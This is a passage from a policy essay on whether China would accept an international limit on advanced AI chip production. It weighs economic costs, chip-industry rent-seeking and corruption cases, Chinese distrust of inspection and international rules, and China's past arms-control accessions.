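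China also bought 591.7 billion chips from abroad. The National Bureau of Statistics put chip imports at 3,035.5 billion yuan and exports at 1,444.2 billion yuan, so China spent more than twice as much on foreign chips as it earned from chip exports. Some of the imported chips leave the country again inside phones and computers.

Chinese chip exports were worth $302 billion from January to September 2026, 108 per cent more than a year earlier, according to customs data in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Çin’in çip ihracatında dikkat çeken artış!* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, credited the AI boom but thought the progress of China's own industry was more important (Global Times' *China’s semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (2026)). He expected exports of about $298 billion for the whole year, but they passed that figure within weeks.

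The September figures don't fit his explanation well. The value of chip exports rose 136 per cent that month, but the number of chips exported rose only 1 per cent. Industry insiders attributed most of the growth to the soaring price of memory (City News Service's *September Surge* (2026)), though a shift towards better chips could also have raised the average price. Export value was still growing at that rate in October, when it came to $39.59 billion (Global Times' *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026)).

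### What a limit would cost

The bureau publishes only a single total for all chips, so estimating how much advanced chips contribute to the economy requires assumptions. Total chip exports in 2025 were equal to about 1 per cent of GDP, which was 140.19 trillion yuan (China Daily, 2026). If Chinese firms sell as much at home as they export, half the value of all these sales is added in China, and a tenth of that added value comes from advanced chips, then stopping all advanced production would cost about 144 billion yuan a year, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. If the advanced share were three times as large, the loss would be 0.3 per cent, still far below the shortfall of 2022.

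A rough check also suggests that halting advanced chip production would have little direct effect on China's GDP. The Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the main Chinese maker of advanced processors, had revenue of about $8 billion in 2024, less than 0.05 per cent of GDP, and much of that came from older chips. Chip designers such as Huawei earn more on each processor than SMIC does, but they would have to earn many times more for the loss to be a significant share of GDP. A halt would also save the state some of what it spends on subsidies.

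A broad definition of "advanced" could raise this cost considerably. The MIRI draft's 28-nanometre threshold, for example, covers much of the memory that China now sells at high prices. The draft would let firms keep making ordinary chips of this kind, but if negotiators halted all the production that the threshold covers, the direct loss might approach 1 per cent of GDP.

China would also lose as a buyer. Branwen himself warned that slowing hardware progress would probably keep the price of processing power high and hurt poorer countries. If a worldwide limit raised the price of China's imported chips by 10 per cent, its import bill would rise by about 300 billion yuan a year at 2025 volumes, twice the estimated loss from stopping advanced production. Foreign customers would pay part of this increase when they bought Chinese exports containing those chips.

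A larger indirect loss would come from goods used with AI chips. Chen Jing, vice president of a technology research institute in China, lists servers, memory, optical modules, circuit boards, power supplies and cooling systems among the Chinese products that the AI boom has helped sell (Global Times' *China's foreign trade surges 31.2% in October* (2026)). If fabs everywhere stopped making AI chips, China would lose much of this demand as orders for new data centres dwindled.

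China depends on such exports more than usual because its other sources of growth are weak. Retail sales rose just 1.1 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026 (Financial Express' *China’s economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026)). China's trade surplus passed $1 trillion in ten months, and analysts at Macquarie, an Australian bank, wrote that the outlook for exports "depends on how long the AI boom will last" (Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s trade surplus tops $1 trillion as exports surge* (2026)).

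Chip exports alone brought in about $157 billion more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, or about 1 per cent of GDP over those months. Most of the increase came from higher prices, which raise incomes but don't count towards real growth. Still, growth is only a tenth of a percentage point above the bottom of China's target range, so Chinese leaders would notice the loss. They would notice it much less if they signed after the boom had ended.

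The gains from AI that China would forgo could be larger than all of these losses, but nobody knows how large they are. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 per cent over ten years. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put the gain for the United States at about 1 per cent. They disagree mainly about how much work AI will take on. Acemoglu assumed about 5 per cent of tasks within ten years, while the Goldman economists assumed up to a quarter of current work. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, which makes the lower estimate seem less reliable, but firms may still be slow to reorganise around them.

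Under a limit, China would lose only the part of the gain that depends on additional chips. If that part were between a quarter and three-quarters, the loss would be between 0.25 and 5.25 per cent of GDP by the end of the decade, or between 350 billion and 7.4 trillion yuan a year on the economy of 2025. Even this wide range assumes that AI would have roughly the effect in China that the two forecasts predicted elsewhere. The gain could be much larger than either forecast if AI took over most research, as many advocates of a limit expect, but those advocates consider such systems too dangerous to build. How much of that larger gain a government should count depends on whether it agrees with them about the danger.

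A loss of this kind also has different political effects from closing a fab, because nobody is laid off from an industry that never existed. The Chinese government put employment first when growth collapsed in 2020, and AI that replaced workers quickly could raise GDP while making the government less popular. Faster production would also do little by itself for an economy that already struggles to sell its goods at home. The planners behind AI Plus evidently expect the benefits to outweigh these problems, but a leadership worried mainly about public discontent might be less sure.

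Research that Eaton and Hasmath cite suggests that people judge their government against a moving standard. If so, the Chinese public's reaction to an agreement would also depend on whether it held other countries back. Bruce Dickson, writing in the same volume as Holbig, argues that poor responses to COVID-19 abroad strengthened the Party's legitimacy at home. Chinese people might similarly tolerate slower progress in AI if American progress slowed too. They would find it much harder to accept if American AI kept improving while China kept to the agreement.

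## Rent-seeking and the interests of the chip industry

If a production limit cost China a tenth of a per cent of GDP, most of the loss would fall on a few companies and the officials who had backed them. They would have much stronger reasons to fight an agreement than anyone else would have to defend it. Branwen's second premise in *Slowing Moore's Law* reflects this worry that the interests behind the fabs could defeat an agreement.

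The premise holds only if people in the Chinese chip industry depend partly on state privileges and have enough influence to keep the government from signing. There is plenty of evidence that they depend on such privileges, but rather little that they have that much influence.

### Rent-seeking, bribery and lobbying

A chipmaker that persuades a city to give it free land, or a ministry to keep out a foreign competitor, is seeking rents, and may be doing so legally. Bribing an official is one way to get such a privilege, but people also pay bribes for small things like a quicker permit. Much lobbying has nothing to do with rents. A fab owner who complains to the city about power cuts, for example, just wants to produce more.

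Caixin's *How a Chinese Police Chief Cashed In on a Pre-IPO Chip Venture* (2025) reports that a court sentenced Wang Qiaoquan, the former police chief of Xuzhou, to 13.5 years in prison for taking bribes worth 30.31 million yuan. Nearly 7 million yuan of that came from shares in a chip company, which he had acquired cheaply before its planned stock market listing. Chinese cities legally spend far more than these amounts on chip projects.

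The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang, in *China's Gilded Age* (2020), divides corruption into petty theft, large-scale embezzlement, "speed money" that gets people past obstacles, and "access money" that buys exclusive privileges from powerful officials. She argues that access money became the dominant kind in China as the economy grew. It encouraged businesses to invest, because the privileges were profitable, but it also distorted what they invested in. If she is right, corruption around chip projects encourages companies to build more fabs, and everyone who has paid for access has an interest in construction continuing.

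### The Big Fund and the competition for fabs

The central government supports the industry mainly by providing cheap capital. In 2014 it set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. According to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024), the fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total of 687 billion yuan, spread over more than a decade, equals about half a per cent of China's GDP in 2025.

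Nearly all the fund's owners belong to the state. Caixin's *Another ‘Big Fund’ Honcho Under Corruption Probe* (2022) names the Ministry of Finance, China Development Bank, China Mobile and the cigarette monopoly China Tobacco as the investors in the first round. The ministry also has the largest stake in the third round, and six state banks together hold another third.

This ownership weakens Branwen's account of corporations defending themselves against a government. If a halt made the Big Fund's investments worthless, the Ministry of Finance would lose the most, and it takes orders from the leaders who would decide on the agreement. Those leaders would count the ministry's losses as a cost to the state, but the ministry could hardly resist their decision.

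Private shareholders also have something to lose. In *National Industrial Investment Fund and Enterprise Value*, Luo, Song and Xie of Sun Yat-sen University compared chip companies, before and after the Big Fund invested in them, with companies it had not invested in. They found that the investment significantly raised a company's value by making it easier to raise money and lifting market confidence. They consider this a success for the policy. But investors would also pay more for a company if they expected it to keep receiving state favours, so the result doesn't show how much of the extra value comes from better chips.

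Local governments added their own money. South China Morning Post's *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal* reports that provinces across the country started chip ventures in response to Beijing's campaign. Fabs appeal to local leaders with growth targets because building one adds to the local economy years before it makes a chip. These leaders compete by offering land, cash and loans, so a founder with little money can use one city's offer to get a better one from another. Between 2019 and 2021, six multibillion-dollar chip projects failed.

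The best known of them was Wuhan Hongxin, founded in late 2017 to make 14- and 7-nanometre chips. It hired one of Taiwan's most famous semiconductor engineers, although its majority owner was a private company with no record in chipmaking. In July 2020 a local government report revealed that the project lacked 112.3 billion of its planned 128 billion yuan. Hongxin shut down in June 2021 without producing any chips commercially, and Lim attributes the funding gap to malpractice and fraud.

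Hongxin's founders got their money from a district government in Wuhan. The project never qualified for national support, because it had not finished acquiring its land or completed its environmental reports. In October 2020 the national planning agency warned that officials who backed such projects would be held responsible for the losses. So the founders took advantage of a policy that Beijing had set for its own reasons, and nothing suggests that they influenced it.

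### The prosecutions since 2022

The investigators reached the Big Fund itself in July 2022. Within a month they had confirmed inquiries into at least six current and former executives of the fund and of Sino IC Capital, which manages its money, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China’s Scandal-Struck Chip Industry ‘Big Fund’* (2022). The six included Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, and Lu Jun, who had run Sino IC Capital until 2020. After six months, the Party expelled Lu for bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power. Among other things, he had bought and decorated company properties for his "personal enjoyment", Cao reports in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft*.

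The fund made no new investments for some months and then resumed under a new president. In March 2024 prosecutors indicted Lu for bribery. Two months later the government launched the third round, which was about as large as the first two combined. Chinese leaders evidently still wanted the chips despite the bribery case.

The largest company to fall was Tsinghua Unigroup. Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* describes how its chairman, Zhao, turned an obscure state-owned company into China's most influential chip group by buying other companies. Unigroup bought the phone-chip designer Spreadtrum for $1.78 billion in 2013 and founded Yangtze Memory Technologies, now the leading Chinese maker of flash memory, in 2016. The following year, Unigroup reportedly received 150 billion yuan in funding from China Development Bank and the Big Fund. When it first defaulted on a bond, in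 November 2020, it owed more than 200 billion yuan. A government-led consortium took it over in 2022.

In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave Zhao a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which usually means life in prison or less. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) reports that the court found he had helped an associate obtain state assets worth over 470 million yuan through property deals. It also found that he had cost the state more than 890 million yuan by steering business to associates, and had cost a listed company another 46 million.

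These sums add up to 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1 per cent of Unigroup's debts. Xiao suspects that they are only a fraction of the total waste and corruption. Even so, most of the borrowed money probably went on legal acquisitions and expansion. Being able to borrow so much because of state backing was worth far more to Unigroup than anything the court found Zhao had diverted.

### Whether the industry could block an agreement

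Chinese leaders have removed powerful people in other strategic industries too. In July 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence to He Wenzhong, a former deputy general manager of China Electronics Technology Group, for taking over 289 million yuan in bribes (Cao 2025, *Former tech group deputy manager sentenced for bribery in Hebei*). The group is a shareholder in the Big Fund. Tan Ruisong, a former chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC, received the same sentence in March 2026 for offences that brought him more than 700 million yuan, and his successor had lost his seat in China's parliament a month earlier (The Straits Times, *Former Chinese aerospace executive handed suspended death sentence over corruption, insider trading*).

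The vulnerability of these managers doesn't show that their industry is unable to block a national policy. They were punished for stealing and taking bribes while their industries were doing what Beijing wanted, and none of them was punished for resisting a policy. Tan's offences also spanned three decades, which suggests that the government's oversight is limited. The industry's interests can also remain the same when its managers are replaced, since Unigroup's new owners presumably want its investments to be profitable as much as Zhao did.

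In *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), Scott Kennedy compared the steel, consumer electronics and software industries and found that companies regularly lobbied the central government and sometimes changed its economic policies. Their methods depended on the structure of the industry, and large firms often went straight to officials. The big chip companies have this kind of access. The *People's Daily* reported that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi at a meeting with business leaders that he was less worried than before about China's lack of home-made chips.

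Still, Kennedy studied taxes, prices and technical standards, where leaders may have no strong view and need the companies' knowledge. China's top leaders would decide on a chip agreement themselves. Companies would have more influence over its details, such as whether "advanced" means 28 nanometres or something finer, because negotiators would need engineers to tell them what production each definition would stop.

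China has previously joined an international agreement that threatened a powerful domestic industry. China Tobacco, the state monopoly, pays the state more than a trillion yuan a year and also regulates the cigarette trade. It took part in China's negotiations over the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which China still ratified in 2005. Two decades later, China had no national ban on smoking in indoor public places, partly because the monopoly helped carry out the convention. But the convention does not limit how many cigarettes a country makes, so joining it hurt the tobacco industry less than a limit on chip production would hurt chipmakers.

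In the other case, the Chinese government began in 2000 to refund most of the value-added tax on chips made in China, while importers paid the full 17 per cent on foreign chips. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization in March 2004, and by July China had agreed to end the refund. Chipmakers lost a valuable privilege, though the industry was small then and the government soon found other ways to support it.

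A chip lobby could probably weaken an agreement that the leadership wanted, but it would be unlikely to prevent one, especially since the leadership has already acted against the internet platforms, which were much richer than the chipmakers are. The lobby would have the most influence if the leaders already leaned towards refusing, because it would only have to give them reasons, such as a confident forecast of when Chinese fabs will catch up. But rent-seeking would then explain little about the refusal, since the leaders' own aim of self-sufficiency would account for it.

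### How export controls protect Chinese chipmakers

Chinese chipmakers already profit from the conflict that an agreement would be meant to calm. The US export controls meant that Chinese companies that had bought data-centre chips from Nvidia had to consider Chinese ones, even if they preferred the American ones. Linghao Bao, an analyst whom Lim interviewed in 2024, said the controls made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives", and Alibaba was reportedly considering Huawei as a supplier of AI chips. Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that had lost money for years, reported in 2025 that its first-half revenue had risen more than fortyfold.

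Export controls help some Chinese chip companies and hurt others. The controls on chipmaking tools protect Chinese toolmakers from foreign competition, but they also deny Chinese fabs ASML's EUV machines. Designers like Huawei have gained customers but lost access to TSMC, which used to make their best processors. The clearest beneficiaries are companies selling to Chinese buyers who would otherwise have bought abroad.

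Much of this protection now comes from Beijing, which has blocked most H200 imports since Washington agreed to allow the sales. The supply club would therefore threaten Chinese AI chipmakers more than help them, because it offers China the right to buy their competitors' products. The MIRI draft also allows such sales between member states, so Chinese chipmakers would have to rely on Beijing to keep restricting imports.

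Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have the opposite interest from the chipmakers, because they need the best chips they can get. They are also larger, so if lobbying had decided the matter, they might well have prevailed on the H200. Beijing sided with the chipmakers, most likely because self-sufficiency is its own policy. A strong chip lobby could also explain the decision, but it would have had to out-lobby some of the richest companies in China.

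### Production ceilings as a source of profit

A ceiling on chip output restricts supply, which raises the price buyers pay, and whoever holds a share of the permitted total can collect the increase. Chip companies could therefore profit from a limit, although Branwen assumed they would oppose any. Suppose a company makes 100 chips at a cost of 600 yuan each and sells them for 1,000, for a profit of 40,000 yuan. If a quota cuts its output to 80 chips and scarcity raises the price to 1,300, its profit rises to 56,000. The quota also keeps new competitors out.

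Chinese refrigerant makers are already subject to a similar limit. In 2024 China began to cap production of hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases used in air conditioners, under an international agreement to phase them down. The price of R32, one of the most common, rose from about 17,000 yuan a tonne at the start of the year to over 40,000 at the end. Zhejiang Juhua, one of the largest producers, reported that its net profit had roughly doubled, to about 2 billion yuan. Producers with profits like these have little reason to want the cap repealed.

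The government based each producer's quota on its output from 2020 to 2022, so companies produced as much as they could in those years, often at a loss, to secure a larger share. Chipmakers would do the same if they expected a ceiling based on future output, and cities would have another reason to subsidise fabs. Negotiators could avoid such a race by choosing a past base year, but Chinese companies would object, because they expect to make far more AI chips soon than they made in the past.

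China's quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show that a quota doesn't guarantee profits. In 2010 the government cut export quotas by about 40 per cent. World prices soared, and the next year the largest producer, now called China Northern Rare Earth, reported more than four times its 2010 profit. China dropped the export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but it kept separate quotas on mining. It raised the mining quotas from 105,000 tonnes in 2017 to 270,000 in 2024, by which time only two state-owned groups received them. With more supply and weak prices, Northern Rare Earth's profit fell from about 6 billion yuan in 2022 to about 1 billion in 2024, even though it held about 70 per cent of the quota.

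A ceiling on chips would make Chinese companies richer only if it was tight enough to keep prices high, and only if they did not expect to grow much without it. In the invented example, a company that had hoped to double its output at the old price, for a profit of 80,000 yuan, would do worse under the quota. The refrigerant makers had more capacity than they could profitably use. Chinese makers of AI chips, by contrast, have more demand than they can meet and are expanding as fast as their tools allow. They may come to favor a ceiling once their growth slows, or immediately if China's share of the total leaves them enough room to expand.

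A complete halt would leave no new chips to sell at the higher price. Scarcity would instead enrich those who already owned AI chips, and few of those owners are Chinese. The fabs would have strong reasons to resist, but the state could afford to compensate them. Paying SMIC its 2024 revenue to leave its fabs idle would cost less than 60 billion yuan a year, slightly less than the Big Fund raised in an average year between 2014 and 2024.

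## Distrust of international rules and of inspection

The state could pay its chipmakers for lost output, but money would not reassure a government that distrusted the agreement itself. Branwen's third premise does not distinguish between three kinds of distrust, each of which would make China behave differently. If the government regards law as a weapon, it might eagerly sign an agreement to constrain its rival and break it later. If it thinks the existing rules favour the United States, it will reject terms that others have written but may accept terms it helped to write. If it suspects inspectors of spying, it may agree to a limit but refuse the checks that would convince other countries it was complying.

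Seeing law as a weapon therefore gives China little reason to stay out of an agreement, though it might make the United States wary of letting China in.

### *Unrestricted Warfare* and legal warfare

Branwen cited only one source for the idea of legal warfare, *Unrestricted Warfare*, a February 1999 book by two senior colonels of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui. According to U.S. Embassy Beijing's *PLA Colonels on "Unrestricted Warfare"* (1999), both worked in air force political departments. These departments handle propaganda and troop loyalty and do not plan operations.

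Qiao and Wang argued that anything that can do harm can be a weapon, including a planned stock market crash, a computer virus or online rumours about a country's leaders. A weaker country could combine such methods against a stronger one that had prepared only for battle. Both men had taken part in the PLA's 1996 exercises in the Taiwan Strait, when the United States sent two aircraft carriers, and Nan Li suspects that this experience prompted the book. His commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research institute, *Unrestricted Warfare And Chinese Military Strategy* (2002), mentions international law among the many methods they discuss, along with smuggling, hostage taking and assassination. "Unrestricted" refers to the methods, since Qiao and Wang wanted a country's aims to stay limited.

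*Unrestricted Warfare* is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes. Nan Li describes it as a challenge to the school of thought that then dominated the PLA's command and staff colleges and was preparing for short, high-technology wars against weaker neighbours. Van Messel, a US Marine Corps officer who studied the book a few years later, considered it a collection of old techniques rather than a doctrine an army could carry out. *Unrestricted Warfare is Not China's Master Plan*, a paper from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, attributes some of the book's fame abroad to publishers who added the subtitle "China's Master Plan to Destroy America".

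On the other hand, the book's publisher belonged to the army. The introduction to the translated extracts in OODA Loop's *Unrestricted Warfare* takes this as a sign that someone in authority approved. Nan Li thought many political officers might share the book's outlook, and he expected the PLA to absorb some of its ideas, such as cyber warfare. The book is therefore good evidence of an opinion that some Chinese officers held in 1999, but it provides little evidence of how the Party's leaders regard treaties.

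The PLA did later adopt an official doctrine of legal warfare. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Winning Without Fighting*, regulations issued on 5 December 2003 instructed the PLA's General Political Department to conduct "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal). Legal warfare means using legal arguments to justify one's own operations and discredit the enemy's. A 2004 PLA training text conceded that law cannot kill anyone directly but recommended it for weakening the enemy's ability to fight, according to a Washington Times report (2026) published when an English translation came out.

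This doctrine is better evidence than the book because PLA units have to follow it, but it is narrower. Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* traces how the PLA placed the three warfares under "wartime political work", so the doctrine covers how to fight a war, not whether China's diplomats should negotiate a limit on chips.

Other countries also use law this way. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe the chip war as a rivalry that all the major players wage largely through law, and count new regulations and legal powers among their most important tools. The United States, for example, uses export controls and still signs treaties, so China could do the same.

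### Rules that China did not write

Beijing's rejection of a 2016 ruling on the South China Sea is the usual example of its distrust of international rules. The Philippines brought the case in 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the Convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, which China had exempted from compulsory settlement in 2006.

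On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled that they could decide most of the case. They found no legal basis for the historic rights China claimed to resources inside its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the sea. The award binds both countries under the Convention, but Beijing declared it null and void.

Distrust of a Western-made system would explain this response, but so would ordinary self-interest. Powerful states seldom obey outside judges on questions of security, whatever they think of international rules in general. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already walked out of the proceedings, and it ignored the judgment. It has also never joined the Law of the Sea Convention.

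China's leaders also praise international law. At a summit in Tianjin in September 2025, Xi Jinping proposed a Global Governance Initiative, whose principles include the sovereign equality of states, the international rule of law and support for the United Nations. He said rules should apply equally to everyone and that a few countries should not impose their own "house rules" on the rest.

China's State Council Information Office took the same line two months later in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It complained that "a handful of countries" cut supply chains and restrict technology in the name of non-proliferation, and said that the "discriminatory and exclusive" rules of country blocs cannot replace norms that all countries accept.

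China's praise for the UN is easier to reconcile with its rejection of the award given that it has influence in the UN that it lacks over a panel of arbitrators. It has a veto in the Security Council, and it courts the support of developing countries, which form the majority in the General Assembly. In 2021 it proposed a General Assembly resolution on the right of all states to exchange technology for peaceful purposes, in effect a protest against export controls.

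If this is how Beijing chooses which rules to respect, whether it joins a chip agreement will depend a good deal on who runs it. A supply club of American allies whose standards China had no vote on would be the kind of bloc the white paper condemns. The MIRI draft should be easier to accept because it gives China a veto. Beijing might still object that the draft sets up a new body outside the UN and gives developing countries no say at first.

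But that objection may not be very firm, because China seems able to tolerate exclusive clubs that it has already joined. It belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters outside the UN that restricts sales of nuclear technology, and says in the white paper that it takes an active part in the group's discussions.

### Hidden switches and visiting inspectors

Giving China a vote would do less to ease its fear of spying. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made weak enough to sell in China under US rules. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. According to TRT World, the regulator said American experts had revealed "mature" technology in Nvidia's chips for tracking, locating and remotely shutting them down. Nvidia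 denied that its chips had back doors.

In its notice, the regulator relied on statements by American experts and politicians and mentioned no tests of its own. But the American interest in tracking was real. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) noted that in May a US congressman, Bill Foster, had proposed requiring Nvidia to build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling to China.

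The summons may also have been meant to steer buyers towards Chinese chips. It came about two weeks after the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator could therefore frighten customers without banning anything. China could easily have been motivated by both security and a wish to promote its own chips, since a government that wanted self-sufficiency for security reasons would hardly have distinguished between the two.

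Whatever the motive, the regulator objected to the same functions that designers of chip agreements want to use, such as the remote switches in the MIRI draft and the expiring certificates in Belfield's scheme. An agreement could make such devices less alarming by letting Chinese engineers examine the design, putting the same device in American chips, and giving China a veto over its use. But the manufacturer could still add a second, secret switch. China could be surer of chips it had made itself, but the Americans would then have the same worry about those.

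Visits by inspectors raise older suspicions. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute at sea, China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American experts present. They found none of the chemicals, but the United States refused to apologise. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A Chinese official could cite that case to argue that inspection can be a cover for spying.

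Yet China does accept inspectors. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member state according to its own white paper, and 508 of these were at civilian industrial plants. The white paper also supports a binding verification system for the ban on biological weapons and an internationally verifiable ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. Supporting these new treaties commits China to little while nobody is close to concluding them, but the chemical inspections have actually taken place.

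China's position on nuclear weapons is much more guarded. It says in its white paper that each country should decide voluntarily how much to disclose, and that transparency about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) cautions that more detail about the arsenal was never likely. A similar attitude to chips would make an agreement worthless, since a promise about how fabs will be used does not reveal how many chips they make.

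Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has attributed China's nuclear secrecy to the weakness of its arsenal. An enemy that doesn't know how many missiles a small force has cannot be confident of destroying them all in a first strike, so the state with fewer weapons has more to lose from openness.

Chinese fabs are in a somewhat similar position. American officials would like to know how many working AI chips the fabs make, which foreign tools they use and which suppliers still sell to them, because this would help the officials tighten export controls. An inspector in a chemical plant is unlikely to learn anything so useful to a rival government. The 701 inspections therefore suggest that Chinese leaders don't object to inspection on principle, but not that they would open their best fabs. They would probably be more willing to do so if the agreement relaxed the export controls,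 because American officials could then do less damage with what the inspectors learned.

Of the four designs for an agreement, this kind of distrust counts most against monitored production and least against a halt that shuts fabs entirely.

### Arms control as a "struggle"

Chris McGuire, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, he argues that the Chinese government would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as arms control and therefore distrust it. According to McGuire, leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union's strategic position and contributed to its decline.

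McGuire adds that China has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Before it, American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons. Within nine months of the crisis, their governments had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks the experience gave both sides a sense of responsibility that Chinese leaders lack.

That history leaves out 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border and Moscow hinted at striking China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing that October. But they responded by improving relations with Washington rather than negotiating arms limits with Moscow, so McGuire may be right that the habit never formed.

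His claim about the strategists is hard to assess because he doesn't name them or their writings. "Struggle" is also a stock word in Party language, which officials apply to diplomacy and anti-corruption work as readily as to war. And Chinese officers have drawn other lessons from the Soviet collapse. The authors of *Unrestricted Warfare* thought the Soviet Union had bankrupted itself in an arms race, and that the United States was making the same mistake. On that view, Moscow would have done better with more arms control. Zhang Zhaozhong, a professor at China's National Defense University, wrote in 1999 that Russia's experience showed how much China needed good relations with the United States and other large countries. (The U.S. Embassy Beijing report quotes him as an example of the calmer military view.)

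These officers were writing when China was far weaker, and none of them made policy. Xi, who does make policy, has blamed the Soviet collapse mainly on the Soviet party losing its ideological conviction and its control over the army. That explanation does not bear on whether limiting weapons is worthwhile.

The November 2025 white paper mentions neither the "struggle" nor the Soviet concessions. It describes arms control as a barrier against war and says China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties. Guo Xiaobing, a Chinese commentator, praised it in the state-run Global Times as proof of China's sense of responsibility (Guo (2025), in *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China*). This is weak evidence against McGuire, because a government that considered treaties a trick would be unlikely to tell foreign readers so, and a newspaper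 it controls would be unlikely to contradict it.

The white paper accuses "a certain country", meaning the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" and of undermining arms control by leaving agreements. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. McGuire describes a different worry, that concessions ruined the Soviet Union. Someone who believes that will oppose even an agreement that both sides keep. But someone who expects the Americans to withdraw might accept an agreement that made leaving slow and difficult, as the MIRI draft does.

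McGuire does not think Chinese distrust is permanent. He expects Beijing to negotiate seriously if the American lead in AI grows much wider, which suggests he thinks China's relative position matters more than its beliefs about treaties.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks devoted to AI. McGuire cites the meeting as evidence of China's bad faith. He writes that the Americans sent technical experts who set out the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He infers that Beijing sees talks on AI safety as a way to get technology.

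*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), describes much the same meeting but blames the choice of delegates. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of technical experts, while political and foreign policy officials represented China. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the conversation drifted into politics and trade as a result. They want both governments to send senior officials and experts to the new AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026.

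In a statement afterwards, China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that the Chinese delegation had stated its firm opposition to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

All three accounts are compatible with the Chinese side having raised export controls, and the Foreign Ministry evidently wanted this known, but the accounts differ on what it means. Beijing chose its own delegates, so the mismatch that MacCarthy and Schonander describe may reflect what China wanted to discuss. Complaining about export controls is not necessarily a sign of bad faith, since a government that believes the United States is using chips to hold it back would naturally raise them at a meeting about AI. McGuire was also close to the policy that the Chinese delegates were attacking, and he now wants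 to tighten it.

McGuire and the Brookings authors agree that future talks on AI safety should leave out export controls. That may be feasible for talks about testing methods or cyber attacks. But negotiators of a limit on chip production would have to discuss export controls, because they would be deciding who may make and buy advanced chips.

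## When China has joined agreements that limit weapons or production

China used to distrust arms control much more than it does now. In 1963 it called the first treaty against nuclear tests a fraud, and in 1968 it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet between 1991 and 1997 it joined that treaty, signed a complete ban on nuclear tests, ratified a ban on chemical weapons and agreed to phase out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Someone applying Branwen's premises in 1985 would probably have predicted that China would refuse all four.

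A country can join many treaties without giving up anything it wanted, so how much this counts against his prediction about chips depends on what China gave up by joining.

| Agreement | First position and accession | What China already had | What it gave up | What it received | Inspection it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Refused in 1968; joined in 1992 | Nuclear weapons since 1964 | Freedom to help others get them | Recognition as a nuclear power; a way out of isolation | Only of civilian sites that it offers |
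| Nuclear test ban | Denounced the partial ban of 1963; signed the full ban in 1996 but has not ratified it | Data from 45 tests | Further tests | An end to testing by its rivals | Monitoring stations; no site visits until the treaty is in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Favoured a ban but resisted surprise inspections; ratified in 1997 | Former weapons plants | The right to make or keep such weapons | Japan's duty to remove its wartime shells; trade in restricted chemicals | Routine visits to industry; surprise visits if another member state asks |
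| Nuclear supplier groups | Long an outsider; joined in 1997 and 2004 | A nuclear export industry | Some sales | A say in the rules | None |
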